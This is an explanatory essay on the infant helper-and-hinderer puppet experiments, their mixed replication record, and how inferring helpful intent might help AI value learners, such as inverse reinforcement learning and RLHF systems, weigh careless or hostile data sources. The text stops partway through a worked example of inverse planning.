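# Inferring good intentions from helping and hindering: infants, adults and AI value learners

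## The puppet experiment and the problem it might solve for AI

When people see one agent help or block another, they usually infer what the first agent intended and what sort of agent it is. Developmental psychologists study how early in life this inference appears, and cognitive scientists have built mathematical models of it. It may also be useful in artificial intelligence, where many systems learn their goals from what people do and approve of, even though some of those people are careless or mean harm. A system that could infer good intentions from how people treat each other would have some basis for deciding whom to learn from.

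The best-known evidence that the inference starts in infancy comes from an experiment with wooden shapes. Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom, then at Yale University, published it as *Social evaluation by preverbal infants* (2007).

### The hill task

*The case for social evaluation in preverbal infants* (Hamlin, 2015) describes the set-up. The climber, a red wooden circle with large plastic eyes, starts at the foot of a hill that has a shallow slope and then a steep one. Its pupils always point uphill, so it seems to look at the top. It climbs the shallow slope easily, then tries the steep one twice and comes back down, first from a third of the way up and then from two thirds. It slows as it rises and speeds up as it falls, so it seems to be struggling against gravity.

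On the third try another shape intervenes. In one scene the helper enters from below and bumps the climber up to the top, where the climber bounces for several seconds. In the other scene the hinderer enters from above and bumps the climber down, and the climber rolls end over end to the bottom. In both scenes the climber is the recipient, meaning the agent whose goal the other shape advances or blocks. The helper was a blue square for some infants and a yellow triangle for others, so that a preference for one shape or color would not decide the result.

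Infants saw the two scenes in alternation until their attention fell, which psychologists call habituation. When Hamlin reran the task for her 2015 paper, she counted an infant as habituated once its looking time over three scenes in a row fell below half its total for the first three. A parent then held the infant, keeping their own eyes closed. An experimenter, who did not know which shape had helped, lowered a board with both shapes on it and asked, "Who do you like?" The infant's choice was the first shape it looked at and touched.

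In the 2007 study, all 12 six-month-olds and 14 of the 16 ten-month-olds reached for the helper, according to HealthDay's *Babies Identify and Prefer Helpful People*. If infants reached at random, all 12 would pick the helper about once in 4,000 tries, and at least 14 of 16 would do so about once in 480. However, *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* (2025), a much larger multi-lab study, did not reproduce the preference.

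To test whether infants simply like things that go up, the Yale researchers showed new infants a red block with no eyes that never moved by itself. One shape pushed the block up the hill and another pushed it down, and infants then chose the two pushers at equal rates. A block cannot want to reach the top, so pushing it up doesn't help it. The lack of preference in this case is good evidence against a simple liking for upward motion, but it doesn't rule out explanations based on other visible differences between the scenes, such as the climber's bounce.

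In further comparisons, infants chose between a neutral character and either the helper or the hinderer. They preferred the helper to the neutral character, and the neutral character to the hinderer. So infants seem to be both attracted to helping and put off by hindering, whereas either one alone could have explained the result of the first experiment.

In a second, harder test, infants watched the climber approach one of the two pushers while the experimenters timed how long the infants looked. Scientific American reported that the looking times of ten-month-olds suggested surprise when the climber approached the hinderer, while those of six-month-olds did not. One reading is that the younger infants could judge the pushers for themselves but could not yet work out what the climber would think of them.

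The task is interesting beyond infancy because the infants had nothing at stake, and neither pusher had ever done anything for or to them. The 2007 paper, in a passage quoted by the science journalist Jason Goldman, calls the infant an "unaffected, unrelated (and therefore unbiased) third party". If infants still prefer the helper, they are using how an agent treats a stranger as evidence about that agent. An AI system could in principle use the same kind of evidence about the people it learns from.

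### What a value learner takes for granted

A value learner is an AI system that infers its goals from evidence about what people want, rather than following a goal written in advance. Its sources are the people whose behavior, ratings or writing is in its training data. The case for building a value learner is that written goals tend to leave things out. *Mammalian Value Systems* (2016) argues that a system that starts out uncertain about human values and learns them by observing behavior is much less likely to pursue a badly specified goal.

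The same behavior can be consistent with different values. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025) gives the example of a man who takes a can of anchovies off a shelf. He may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and have misread the can. To infer values from behavior, a learner has to assume something about how wants lead to actions, and the usual assumption is that people act effectively to get what they want.

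Inverse reinforcement learning is the main formal method of this kind. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward function, which gives a number $r(s,a)$ for taking action $a$ in situation $s$, and the system searches for the behavior that collects the most reward. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) follows Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell's 2000 formulation of the inverse problem, in which the system starts from recordings of an expert's behavior and looks for the reward function that would make that behavior sensible. The system can then pursue the inferred reward in situations the expert never faced.

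Real people make mistakes, so many versions treat the demonstrator as noisily rational. In the form that Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017), in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, use, the probability of an action grows with its value to the person:

$$P(a \mid s) \propto \exp\big(\beta\, Q(s,a)\big)$$

Here $Q(s,a)$ is the total reward the person can expect after taking action $a$, and $\beta$ is a positive number that measures how reliably they pick the better option. When $\beta$ is near zero, they choose almost at random, and as it grows, they approach perfect choice. Because $\beta$ measures only competence, no value of it represents ill will.

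The hill task makes the gap easy to see. Suppose an inverse reinforcement learner is given only recordings of the hinderer, which is very competent at arriving on time and getting the climber to the bottom. The learner would correctly infer a reward for climbers being at the bottom of hills, and a system that pursued this reward would push climbers down. The mistake was to choose the hinderer as the expert, and the method has no step for questioning that choice.

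Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the variant that Fisac and colleagues study, assumes by definition that the human and the robot want the same thing. They share one reward function, which only the human knows. In a simulated kitchen with four possible recipes, the robot cooked the right meal 97% of the time when the human chose actions with the robot in mind and the robot read them as deliberate hints, compared with 46% under standard inverse reinforcement learning. The improvement depends on the human being on the robot's side, and the model does not cover a human who wants the meal ruined.

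Preference learners, the value learners whose evidence is people's choices, ratings or demonstrations, include most of today's chatbots. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, lay out the standard procedure. Developers first train a language model to imitate good answers that people have written. They then show raters two answers to the same question and record which one each rater prefers: one example pairs an answer naming Cyril Ramaphosa as president of South Africa with another naming Jacob Zuma. A second model, the reward model, learns to give every answer a score $r$ so that the gap in scores predicts the choices:

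$$P(\text{rater prefers } y_1 \text{ to } y_2) = \sigma\big(r(y_1) - r(y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

If one answer scores 2 points higher than another, for instance, raters are expected to prefer it about 88% of the time. Finally, the developers adjust the language model to produce answers that score well, with a penalty for moving far from its original behavior.

The formula has no term for the rater, so, as Liu and colleagues point out, it treats all raters as sharing one mechanism of preference. Under that assumption, carelessness alone can distort the results. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) removed the most inconsistent raters from existing data, and the majority verdict on whether something was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts.

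Researchers have relaxed the assumption, mostly by allowing for limited competence. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) gives each demonstrator a declared limit on how far their behavior falls short of the best, and keeps only the reward functions that respect every limit. A saboteur would need a limit so loose that their data would rule out almost no reward functions, and somebody would have to know to declare it. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) estimates each rater's reliability from the conflicts between raters, and allows that some labels may be adversarial. But it still judges a rater by comparing their labels with everyone else's.

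### Sincere, careless and hostile users in one data set

Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, built a data set called SafetyMix to measure how much bad sources harm learning. A program learns to sort chat messages into safe and unsafe from 200 labeled examples. The messages are real, but the users, who supply about ten each, are simulated. Sincere users label everything correctly. Careless users, or "lazy trolls", have most of their labels replaced at random. Ordinary trolls flip 80% of their labels. A "gaslight troll" sends only unsafe messages without obvious bad words and labels them all safe.

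| Who makes up the other half of the users | Error with no filter | Error with perfect removal of troll data | Error with the user-and-message filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| More sincere users | 4% | 4% | 5% |
| Careless users | 16% | 6% | 8% |
| Ordinary trolls | 31% | 8% | 12% |
| Gaslight trolls | 21% | 5% | 28% |

Trolls appear to do about twice as much damage as careless users, but much of the difference arises because they get about twice as many labels wrong. Trolls mislabel 80% of the time, while careless users mislabel roughly 40% of the time because a random label is right half the time. We can therefore learn little from this comparison about the effect of malice itself.

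The filter in the last column trains models on part of the data and has them predict the labels in the rest. It drops users whose labels disagree with the predictions too often, then drops suspicious single messages from the remaining users. Judging whole users helps because trolls misbehave repeatedly. Ju and colleagues found the same advantage for a user-level method in real conversations with BlenderBot 3, a public chatbot. Crowdworkers rated 31% of the human messages in those conversations as poor, and 42% of the poor messages as rude or inappropriate.

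Using the filter against gaslight trolls was worse than using no filter. Ju and colleagues suspect this is partly because the data contain no subtle unsafe messages with correct labels. A model trained on such data has little basis for disagreeing with the trolls. Any method that judges people only by their labels has this weakness, because hostile people control the evidence used to judge them.

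### Judging sources by whom they help

The hill task suggests a second kind of evidence. Suppose that the learner could also see how its sources treat other people: whose plans they advance, whose they obstruct. It could then give more weight to data from helpers and less to data from hinderers. A troll with flawless-looking labels might still give themselves away by how they behave toward a third party. (Ju and colleagues call their sincere users "helpers", but those users help only by labeling correctly. In the hill task a helper advances somebody else's goal.)

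The nearest thing to this in the literature is a model of how children acquire morals. Kleiman-Weiner, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2017), in *Learning a commonsense moral theory*, describe a learner who watches people trade one person's welfare against another's. The learner infers how much weight each person puts on principles such as favoring kin, favoring one's own group or valuing everyone. It then chooses its own weights $w_L$ to maximize

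$$U(w_L) = -\sum_i \alpha_i \sum_p \big(w_L^p - w_i^p\big)^2$$

where $w_i^p$ is the weight that person $i$ puts on principle $p$, and $\alpha_i$ is how much the learner currently values person $i$. With the $\alpha_i$ held fixed and positive, the solution is a weighted average. If the learner values Ann three times as much as Bob, and Ann gives a principle weight 1 where Bob gives it 0, the learner settles on 0.75.

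Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues cite the infant work on helping and suggest that engineers could build machines that learn values in this way. Their learner can value people partly for how they treat others, through indirect reciprocity. Its first trust, however, comes from attachment to a caregiver, whatever the caregiver is like, and they warn that a demagogue can become a moral exemplar just as a saint can. *Value Internalization* (2024) compares the people who rate a chatbot's answers to the caregivers whose approval a child internalizes. Its learner also does not first check whether the caregiver means well.

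A brief search found no explicit proposal for an AI system that weights its training data by whom each source helps and hinders. The idea combines developmental psychology and value learning, and it requires four inferences in a row. If a learner got each inference right 90% of the time, with independent errors, it would get all four right only about 66% of the time.

1. Recognize help. The same push helps a climber and does nothing for a block, so the learner has to work out what the recipient wants before it can classify the act. Formal models of this step treat a helper as an agent that counts the recipient's welfare as part of its own.
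2. Separate intent from outcome. Some people try to help and fail, and others do good by accident. The 2007 hill task cannot show whether infants make this distinction, because the helper always succeeds in helping and the hinderer always succeeds in hindering.
3. Move from the act to a character. Someone who helps a friend may be kind to people in general or may only be loyal to that friend. In the hill task each pusher deals with a single climber, which leaves both readings open.
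4. Turn the character into a weight on the data. The infants only reached for a toy, and nobody tested whether they would learn anything from it. A kind source can be wrong about medicine and an unkind one right, so the learner needs a rule for how much good intentions should count, and on which questions.

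## How well the infant finding has replicated

An engineer who wants to copy an inference from infants should first know whether infants make it. In the 2007 study, 26 of the 28 infants reached for the helper. Some laboratories have since replicated this preference and others have not. The largest attempt found no preference.

### The bouncing climber

Scarf, Imuta and colleagues (2012) raised the first serious challenge in *Social Evaluation or Simple Association?*, which pointed out two conspicuous events in the videos from the original experiment. Infants might dislike the climber's collision with the other shape, which happened in both scenes, and enjoy its bounce at the top of the hill, which happened only in the helper's scene. An infant could therefore have reached for the helper because it had appeared alongside the bounce.

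On this cue-based account, observers respond to visible features of a scene, such as upward motion or bouncing. On the rival mentalistic account, observers judge agents by the goals and knowledge they attribute to them. Both accounts predict the original result, so Scarf and colleagues varied when the climber bounced. They showed the hill task to three groups of 16 ten-month-olds. When the climber bounced at the top, as in 2007, 12 infants chose the helper. When it bounced only at the bottom, after the hinderer had pushed it down, 12 chose the hinderer. When it bounced in both places, the infants split evenly. In a smaller experiment, the helper pushed the climber up without a bounce afterwards, and seven of eight infants preferred a neutral shape that had gone up the hill without touching anyone to the helper.

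These groups are small. If infants reached at random, at least 12 of 16 would choose the predicted shape about 4% of the time, or about 8% if the test also counts equally lopsided results in the other direction. The contrast between groups is better evidence. Moving the bounce from the top to the bottom reduced the number of infants who chose the helper from 12 of 16 to 4 of 16, and a gap that large would occur by chance only about once in 80 tries.

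Hamlin replied in 2015 that the climber in these scenes had not clearly shown what it wanted. To compare the two cues, she varied where the climber looked and whether it bounced, and concluded that its gaze toward the top produced the preference. *Infants’ Evaluation of Prosocial and Antisocial Agents* (Margoni and Surian, 2018) lists the details she considered essential: the climber must keep its gaze fixed uphill, move at a changing speed, and go up or down at the end only because another shape is clearly pushing it.

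This reply explains why a preference might disappear, but it has more trouble explaining why one would reverse. If infants could not tell what the climber wanted, they should have chosen at random when it bounced at the bottom, but most of them chose the hinderer. A possible mentalistic explanation is that the climber looked pleased to be at the bottom when it bounced there, so infants may have thought that the shape pushing it down had helped it. The bounce would then be evidence about the climber's goal, and the bouncing results would fit either account.

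### Failed replications and a pooled success

Other laboratories have tried to replicate the original findings. Salvadori, Blazsekova and colleagues (2015), in *Probing the Strength of Infants' Preference for Helpers over Hinderers*, repeated a related puppet show from 2011, in which one puppet struggles to open a box containing a toy and another helps or hinders it. In the 2011 study, 75% of nine-month-olds chose the helper. Two separate teams ran the show again. The first followed the published method as closely as it could, the second made slight changes, and neither found a preference for the helper.

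Margoni and Surian also count three unpublished failures to replicate and one by Cowell and Decety, who recorded infants' brain activity in long sessions that may have tired them. Two of the unpublished failures came from Hamlin and her own co-workers.

Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone (2020) repeated the hill experiment in *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?*. They used three-dimensional animated films and took detailed advice from Hamlin on procedure, which earlier replicators had not had. Their infants were 14 to 16 months old, well past the age at which the preference supposedly appears. Half of them (16 of 32) chose the helper.

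This null result is strong evidence against the 93% preference for the helper found in 2007, but only weak evidence against a modest preference. If the true rate were 93%, 16 or fewer of 32 infants would practically never choose the helper. If it were 64%, that would happen about 7% of the time.

Small, conflicting experiments can be combined in a meta-analysis. Margoni and Surian did this with 26 published and unpublished studies of infants aged 4 to 32 months, which contained 61 separate results from 1,244 infants. Each result was the share of infants who favored a prosocial character over an antisocial one by reaching for it or helping it. The average share was 68%.

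They then looked for signs of publication bias, the tendency of researchers and journals to publish successes and leave failures unpublished. Without such bias, the results of small experiments should scatter evenly around the average, but there were too few low results. A standard correction, which fills in the missing low results as mirror images of the high ones, added 11 hypothetical experiments. The corrected average was 64%, with a 95% interval from 60% to 69%.

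Margoni and Surian found another warning sign in the 24 experiments that tested exactly 16 infants. In eight of them, exactly 12 infants chose the prosocial character, the smallest number that passes a one-tailed significance test. This looks like researchers stopping or publishing once they had a significant result. However, if the true rate were 71%, the figure they used in their own test, 12 would be the most common outcome and would be expected in about five of the 24 experiments, so eight is only a mild excess. Their test did show that the 24 results scatter differently from what a single true rate would produce, although real differences between experiments could also cause that.

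The average also depends on who ran the experiment and what the characters did. Hamlin and her collaborators produced about half of the results, which averaged 71%, while everyone else's averaged 64%. When the characters gave or took objects, 77% of infants favored the giver, but only 63% favored the helper when the characters helped or hindered, before any correction for bias. An overall estimate of 64% is therefore probably slightly too high for the kind of act in the hill task.

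### ManyBabies 4

ManyBabies is a network of infant laboratories that run the same experiment together to recruit far more infants than one laboratory could. Its fourth project, which Hamlin helped lead, repeated the hill task. *Infants’ Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* reports the results. The team preregistered the study by publicly committing to its methods and main analyses beforehand, and every laboratory showed the same films.

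Thirty-seven laboratories across five continents tested 1,018 infants aged 5.5 to 10.5 months and included 567 in the analysis. In the social condition, where a character tried to climb the hill, 49.34% of infants chose the helper. In the nonsocial condition, where the shapes pushed an inanimate object up or down, 55.85% chose the shape that pushed it up. Neither figure differed reliably from 50% or from the other. If infants had been evaluating help, the social figure should have been higher.

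The percentages correspond to 149 of 302 infants in the social condition and 148 of 265 in the nonsocial one. The 95% interval for the helper's share in the social condition runs from about 44% to 55%, which excludes both the meta-analysis's 64% and 60%, the bottom of Margoni and Surian's corrected range. At a true rate of 64%, about 193 infants would be expected to choose the helper, 44 more than did. This calculation treats every infant as independent. Infants tested in the same laboratory may resemble one another, which would widen the interval, but it would have to be about 2.6 times as wide to reach 64%.

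An ordinary significance test can fail to find a preference, but it can't measure the evidence that there is none. Statisticians do that with a Bayes factor, which compares how well two hypotheses predict the data. A Bayes factor of 10 in favor of no preference means that the data are ten times as probable if infants choose at random as they are under the rival hypothesis that infants have a preference. The result depends on the prior, which specifies, before anyone sees the data, how strong that preference is likely to be if it exists.

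How strongly the counts from the social condition favor no preference depends on the prior. With a vague prior, which treats every rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely, they favor no preference by about 14 to 1. With an informed prior, centered near the corrected 64% and with the uncertainty that Margoni and Surian attached to it, they favor no preference by roughly 5,000 to 1. The second ratio is larger because the informed prior gives a more specific prediction, which the counts did not match. In the nonsocial condition, the vague prior yields a ratio of only about 2 to 1, which leaves open whether infants slightly preferred the shape that pushed things up.

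The most serious criticism of the data is that the analysis leaves out 44% of the infants tested. Scarf and colleagues excluded 15 of 63 infants, or 24%, from their bouncing experiment. Infants who drop out or refuse to choose could differ from those who remain, but there is little sign that such exclusions distort the results. In the meta-analysis *Prosocial evaluation*, Tan (2024) found no reliable relationship between the share of infants an experiment dropped for touching both characters or neither and the preferences it reported.

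Michael Frank, a developmental psychologist who took part in the project, reports that infants showed no preference at any age in either condition. The published abstract leaves open the possibility that the preference develops after 10 months. Results from the older infants in Schlingloff and colleagues' experiment don't support that possibility, and neither Tan nor Margoni and Surian found that the preference grows with age.

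The original article contained one result that could have been used to defend the 2007 finding. It reported that infants who had habituated, and so had presumably taken in the scenes, were more likely to choose the helper or the up-pusher than infants who had not (53.29% against 49.21%). Lucca, Yuen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Correction to “Infants’ Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers”*, withdrew that claim because of an error in how the statistical model coded the two conditions. The social condition was coded as 1 and the nonsocial condition as 0, so the number reported for habituation described only the nonsocial condition, in which infants watched an object rather than a climber.

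Lucca and colleagues found no overall effect of habituation after recoding the conditions as 0.5 and −0.5. The estimate was 0.20 on a log-odds scale, with an interval from −0.25 to 0.63. The Bayes factor was 1.73 in favor of no effect, which is close to no evidence either way. Together, the two estimates imply that habituated infants in the social condition were, if anything, slightly less likely to choose the helper. The correction does not change the main result.

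The table sets the hill experiments side by side. The intervals come from the counts alone.

| Experiment | Age in months | Presentation | Chose the helper | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 2007 | 6 and 10 | Live | 26 of 28 | 77–98% |
| Scarf and colleagues, bounce at top | 10 | Live | 12 of 16 | 51–90% |
| Scarf and colleagues, bounce at both | 10 | Live | 8 of 16 | 28–72% |
| Scarf and colleagues, bounce at bottom | 10 | Live | 4 of 16 | 10–49% |
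| Schlingloff and colleagues | 14 to 16 | Film | 16 of 32 | 34–66% |
| ManyBabies 4, social condition | 5.5 to 10.5 | Film | 149 of 302 | 44–55% |

### How a 64% average survives a large null result

After ManyBabies 4, the largest experiment in the field, another team updated the meta-analysis. *Infants' Social Evaluations Revisited* combines 181 results from 4,036 infants aged 0 to 32 months, covering both which character infants chose and how long they looked at each. The pooled preference for the prosocial character is again 64%, with an interval from 61% to 68%.

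Part of the answer is arithmetic. Meta-analyses of this kind usually assume that the true effect varies from one experiment to the next, and they give each result the weight

$$w_i = \frac{1}{v_i + \tau^2}$$

where $v_i$ is the uncertainty due to the number of infants in experiment $i$, and $\tau^2$ is the variance of the true effects between experiments. A larger sample shrinks $v_i$ but does nothing to $\tau^2$. Margoni and Surian estimated $\tau^2$ at 0.27 on the log-odds scale. An experiment with 16 infants, 68% of whom choose the helper, has a $v_i$ of about 0.29 and so a weight of about 1.8. The social condition of ManyBabies 4 has a $v_i$ of about 0.013 and a weight of about 3.5. It has nineteen times as many infants and counts for only twice as much. If we added it to the 61 results from 2018, the average would slip from 68% to 67%.

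This weighting makes sense if the aim is to estimate the average effect across all the puppet shows psychologists might use, because ManyBabies 4 used only one. But it works badly if the small experiments share a bias, because dozens of biased results will then outweigh one unbiased result.

The same $\tau^2$ also implies that about 95% of experiments would have true rates between 43% and 86%. A true rate of 49% for one particular film is low but within that range. So an average of 64% across many kinds of scene, some of them about giving or fairness, does not contradict a rate of 50% for the hill task on film. Because rates vary this much, 64% is not the chance that an infant will prefer the helper in any given scene.

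In the updated analysis, larger samples had smaller effects and live shows had larger effects than films, and both patterns bear on which experiments to believe. Tan found the same difference between live shows and films when looking separately at experiments where infants reached or helped. Margoni and Surian had tested for it earlier and found no reliable difference. The two patterns are hard to separate because a project that gets a large sample by running one experiment in many laboratories has a good reason to use films, so that every laboratory shows exactly the same thing.

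The update detected no publication bias. This is a little surprising because it also found weaker effects in larger samples, a pattern that publication bias tends to produce. Small experiments with weak results are easy to abandon, whereas large experiments usually get published whatever their results. Real differences between small live shows and large filmed studies could produce the same pattern, so it does not prove bias, but the failure to detect bias is not very reassuring either.

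Tan's average for the experiments in which infants reached or helped was 58%, lower than the others, with an interval from 56% to 61%. He calculated that a researcher would need 224 infants to have an 80% chance of detecting a preference that weak, far more than any study he had collected used. ManyBabies 4, which his analysis does not include, had 302 infants in its social condition. The upper end of its interval is 55%, slightly below even Tan's 58%.

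### Newborns who look longer at helping

If reaching is a noisy measure, where infants look may be a better one. Reaching gives only one choice per infant, which tiredness or a preference for yellow can affect. Looking gives a continuous measure and is physically easier for infants. Tan's average effect was larger for looking than for reaching, and 23 infants would be enough to detect it, but the difference between the two measures was not statistically reliable.

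*Human newborns spontaneously attend to prosocial interactions* (Geraci, Surian and colleagues, 2025), which Hamlin co-wrote, reports an experiment with babies about five days old in a maternity ward in Catania. The researchers showed each baby two films of plain gray balls, side by side, for a minute, twice. Coders who did not know which film was on which side measured how long the baby looked at each film.

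In the first experiment, one film showed a ball approaching another and the other film showed it backing away, with no helping in either. Eighteen newborns looked at the approach for 44.5 seconds on average and at the retreat for 25.1 seconds. Another 18 saw similar films in which the second ball never moved by itself, and they looked at both for almost the same time.

The second experiment used a simplified hill, where a ball resting halfway up a slope moved a little way up and slid back, twice. A second ball then pushed it to the top in one film and to the bottom in the other. Newborns looked at the helping film for 45.6 seconds and the hindering film for 30.1 seconds, and 14 of the 18 looked longer at helping. When the first ball was inert, the difference disappeared over the two minutes, with 31.6 seconds for the push up and 37.5 for the push down. A third, preregistered experiment repeated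 the helping and hindering films with 18 more newborns and found almost the same result, with 45.2 seconds for helping and 28.2 for hindering. The researchers had planned to repeat the inert-ball control too, but the lead researcher changed universities and lost access to newborns.

The preregistered repetition makes this finding more reliable than one from a single small study, but the timing of the preference differed between experiments. In the second experiment, the whole preference came from the first minute, when newborns looked at helping for 27.5 seconds and hindering for 12.8. In the second minute they looked at both about equally. The third experiment showed no such change. All the babies were White and Italian, and no other laboratory has yet reported the same finding.

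It is less clear what the newborns were responding to. In the helping film, the ball that is trying to climb and the ball that pushes it both head uphill, while in the hindering film they work in opposite directions. Newborns might simply prefer to watch things that move in agreement. The inert-ball control does not rule this out, because an inert ball has no direction of its own to agree with. Geraci and colleagues acknowledge that their films do not distinguish acting for another agent from acting in line with it. They also suggest that the visual system may pick out such interactions without much reasoning about minds.

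These results are hard to reconcile with Hamlin's 2015 defense of the hill task, in which Hamlin argued that infants several months old need to see the climber gaze uphill before they will favor the helper. The newborns in Catania told the two films apart even though the balls had no faces and therefore no gaze. Both findings could be true if newborns respond to coordinated motion while older infants, when they respond at all, respond to goals. But then the newborns' response would not be an early form of the 2007 result, and the newborn study's success could not make up for the failure of ManyBabies 4.

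A looking preference also may not predict a choice. People look longer at things for many reasons, including puzzlement, and no one tested which character newborns would choose. *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers* (2026) also found a looking preference for helpers at a later age, using a scene with a ball instead of a hill.

### A false positive or the wrong film

Michael Frank's *Some thoughts on ManyBabies 4* (2024) considers two main explanations of the null result. The original finding may have been a false positive or the product of a confound such as the bounce, or the preference may be real and these films may not have elicited it.

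There is good reason to distrust the original number. Suppose that the meta-analyses are right and 64% of infants prefer the helper. The chance that at least 26 of 28 infants would choose it is then

$$\sum_{k=26}^{28}\binom{28}{k}(0.64)^k(0.36)^{28-k} \approx 0.0005$$

or about 0.05%, once in 2,000 experiments. Even somebody who accepts the pooled figure therefore has to explain why the 2007 result was so strong. Selection is part of the explanation, because psychologists run a great many infant experiments and the ones with striking numbers become famous. The Yale show may also have worked unusually well. If 80% of infants preferred the helper in that particular show, a result at least as strong as the original would turn up about 6% of the time. A lively bounce at the top of the hill is one thing that could have raised the rate.

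The literature as a whole is harder to dismiss as false positives, because chance in one laboratory cannot account for all of it. In the 2018 meta-analysis, the 31 results from outside Hamlin's group averaged 64%, as did the 17 unpublished results, which should be less affected by publication bias. However, the researchers who answered a call for unpublished data may not have been typical, and some of the remaining effects may come from cues like the bounce.

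On the other side, Frank points out that ManyBabies 4 tested many infants but only one set of films. The action may have been too fast for infants to follow. He cites research on multi-laboratory studies in which results varied little between populations but a great deal between procedures, and he saw a similar pattern in the first ManyBabies project. Testing a thousand more infants would make the estimate for these films more precise, but it would not show how infants respond to other films or to wooden puppets on a real stage.

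Frank admits that this explanation has a weakness. Experts in the field, including the person who had made the original scenes work, designed a version that was meant to show the effect, and it did not. Given the spread estimated in 2018, only about 7% to 12% of experiments should have a true rate of 49% or lower, depending on whether one starts from the raw or the corrected average. It would be odd for a careful design by experts to end up near the bottom of the range. The explanation is also too easy to reuse, since every failed replication differs from the original in some way that can be blamed afterwards.

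A preregistered project with many different shows, some live and some filmed, could help distinguish the two explanations. If the films were at fault, infants should clearly prefer the helper in a good share of the shows. If the finding was a false positive, the proportion choosing the helper should fall toward 50% in nearly all of them. Nobody has yet reported such a project. For now, the most defensible view is that infants under a year old show little or no preference for the helper in the filmed hill task, that the 2007 figure greatly overstates any general preference, and that a modest preference in some other scenes remains plausible.

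### What a designer can use

If 90% of infants in ManyBabies 4 had reached for the helper, that would have been an important finding about human development. It would have suggested that people start sorting others by how they treat third parties before anyone can teach them to, and perhaps that the sorting needs only simple cues. But it would not have helped the designer of a value learner judge whether the sorting is accurate. The helper and the hinderer are pieces of wood that do nothing outside the show, so no later behavior could show whether an infant chose correctly.

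For the same reason, the null result does not rule out the proposal to judge sources by whom they help. A machine can use evidence that a six-month-old ignores. The designer needs a study that records how people treat strangers and then checks whether the same people give honest labels or sound demonstrations. Reaching experiments cannot provide this evidence, however many infants take part.

The dispute over bouncing is more useful in practice. Suppose an engineer trains a system to identify helpers from recordings in which people who receive help usually smile and say thank you. The system could score well by picking whoever is nearest to the person showing gratitude, and it would then classify a con artist as a helper if the victim was grateful and had not yet noticed the theft. The engineer can test for this with Scarf and colleagues' method, by keeping the act the same, moving the visible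 sign of happiness to the other scene, and checking whether the system's choice moves with it. The engineer should also repeat the test in many different kinds of scene, because using only one kind would repeat the main weakness of ManyBabies 4.

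## How an observer works out that an act is help

An observer can see one agent push another up a hill, but has to infer what the climber wants, and then what the pusher wants, which may depend on the climber's goal. Wanting another agent to succeed or fail is a social goal, meaning a goal defined by another agent's goal. It has no characteristic movement, so a helper may push, clear away a boulder or just step aside, depending on the scene.

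The leading account of how people do this is inverse planning, in which an observer infers an agent's goals and beliefs by asking which ones would make the agent's actions sensible. Researchers had already used it to explain how adults guess which object an agent in a maze is heading for. *Help or Hinder* (Ullman, Baker and colleagues, 2009) extended it to helping and hindering. An engineer who wanted to copy the paper's model would have to supply or estimate every quantity in it, so its details matter.

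### What a helper is after

The model starts with the recipient, agent $i$. In situation $S$, the recipient gets a reward for how things stand and pays a cost for the action $A_i$ it takes:

$$R_i(S, A_i) = r_i(S) - c(S, A_i)$$

The reward $r_i(S)$ is highest at the recipient's goal and falls with distance $d$ from it, according to $\max\{m(1 - d/k),\, 0\}$. The parameter $m$ measures how much the goal matters, and $k$ is the distance at which the reward reaches zero. A drinking fountain has a small $k$ because it is useful only to someone standing next to it, while a flower has a larger $k$ because people can enjoy it from across a room.

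The other agent, $j$, is the possible helper or hinderer. Its reward contains the recipient's:

$$R_j(S, A_j) = \rho\, \mathbb{E}\big[R_i(S, A_i)\big] - c(S, A_j)$$

The middle term is the reward that $j$ expects the recipient to get, given what $j$ thinks the recipient will do. The care weight $\rho$ is the number by which an agent multiplies another's reward when choosing. It is positive for a helper, negative for a hinderer and zero for an indifferent agent, who considers only its own costs. The formula applies to any act that changes how well the recipient does, because nothing in it is specific to pushing or hills.

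Each agent then chooses by the same noisily rational rule as in inverse reinforcement learning:

$$P(A \mid S, G) \propto \exp\big(\beta\, Q(S, A)\big)$$

Here $G$ is the agent's goal, $Q$ is again its expected total reward, with later rewards counting slightly less, and $\beta$ is its competence. A negative care weight $\rho$ represents ill will, so a skilled saboteur has a high $\beta$ and a negative $\rho$.

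These formulas run forward, from goals to actions. The observer has the actions and wants the goals, so the last step is to apply Bayes' rule:

$$P(G_j \mid S, A) \propto P(G_j) \sum_{G_i} P(G_i)\, P(A \mid S, G_i, G_j)$$

Here $S$ and $A$ stand for everything the observer saw. For each goal the second agent might have, the observer multiplies how likely that goal made the observed actions by how plausible the goal was beforehand. The sum runs over the recipient's possible goals because the observer may not know what the recipient wants either.

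### One push up the hill

Suppose a climber's expected reward is 0.9 if a bystander pushes it up, 0.1 if the bystander pushes it down and 0.5 if the bystander does nothing. Pushing reduces the bystander's own reward by 0.2, and $\beta$ is 2. The observer thinks it equally likely that $\rho$ is 1, 0 or −1. To keep the arithmetic short, nobody looks more than one step ahead.

For a helper, pushing up is worth $0.9 - 0.2 = 0.7$, doing nothing is worth 0.5 and pushing down is worth $0.1 - 0.2 = -0.1$. Multiplying by $\beta$ and taking exponentials gives 4.06, 2.72 and 0.82, which add up to 7.59. A helper therefore pushes up with probability $4.06 / 7.59$, or 0.53. The same steps give the other entries:

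| Act | Helper (ρ = 1) | Indifferent (ρ = 0) | Hinderer (ρ = −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push up | 0.53 | 0.29 | 0.11 |
| Do nothing | 0.36 | 0.43 | 0.36 |
| Push down | 0.11 | 0.29 | 0.53 |

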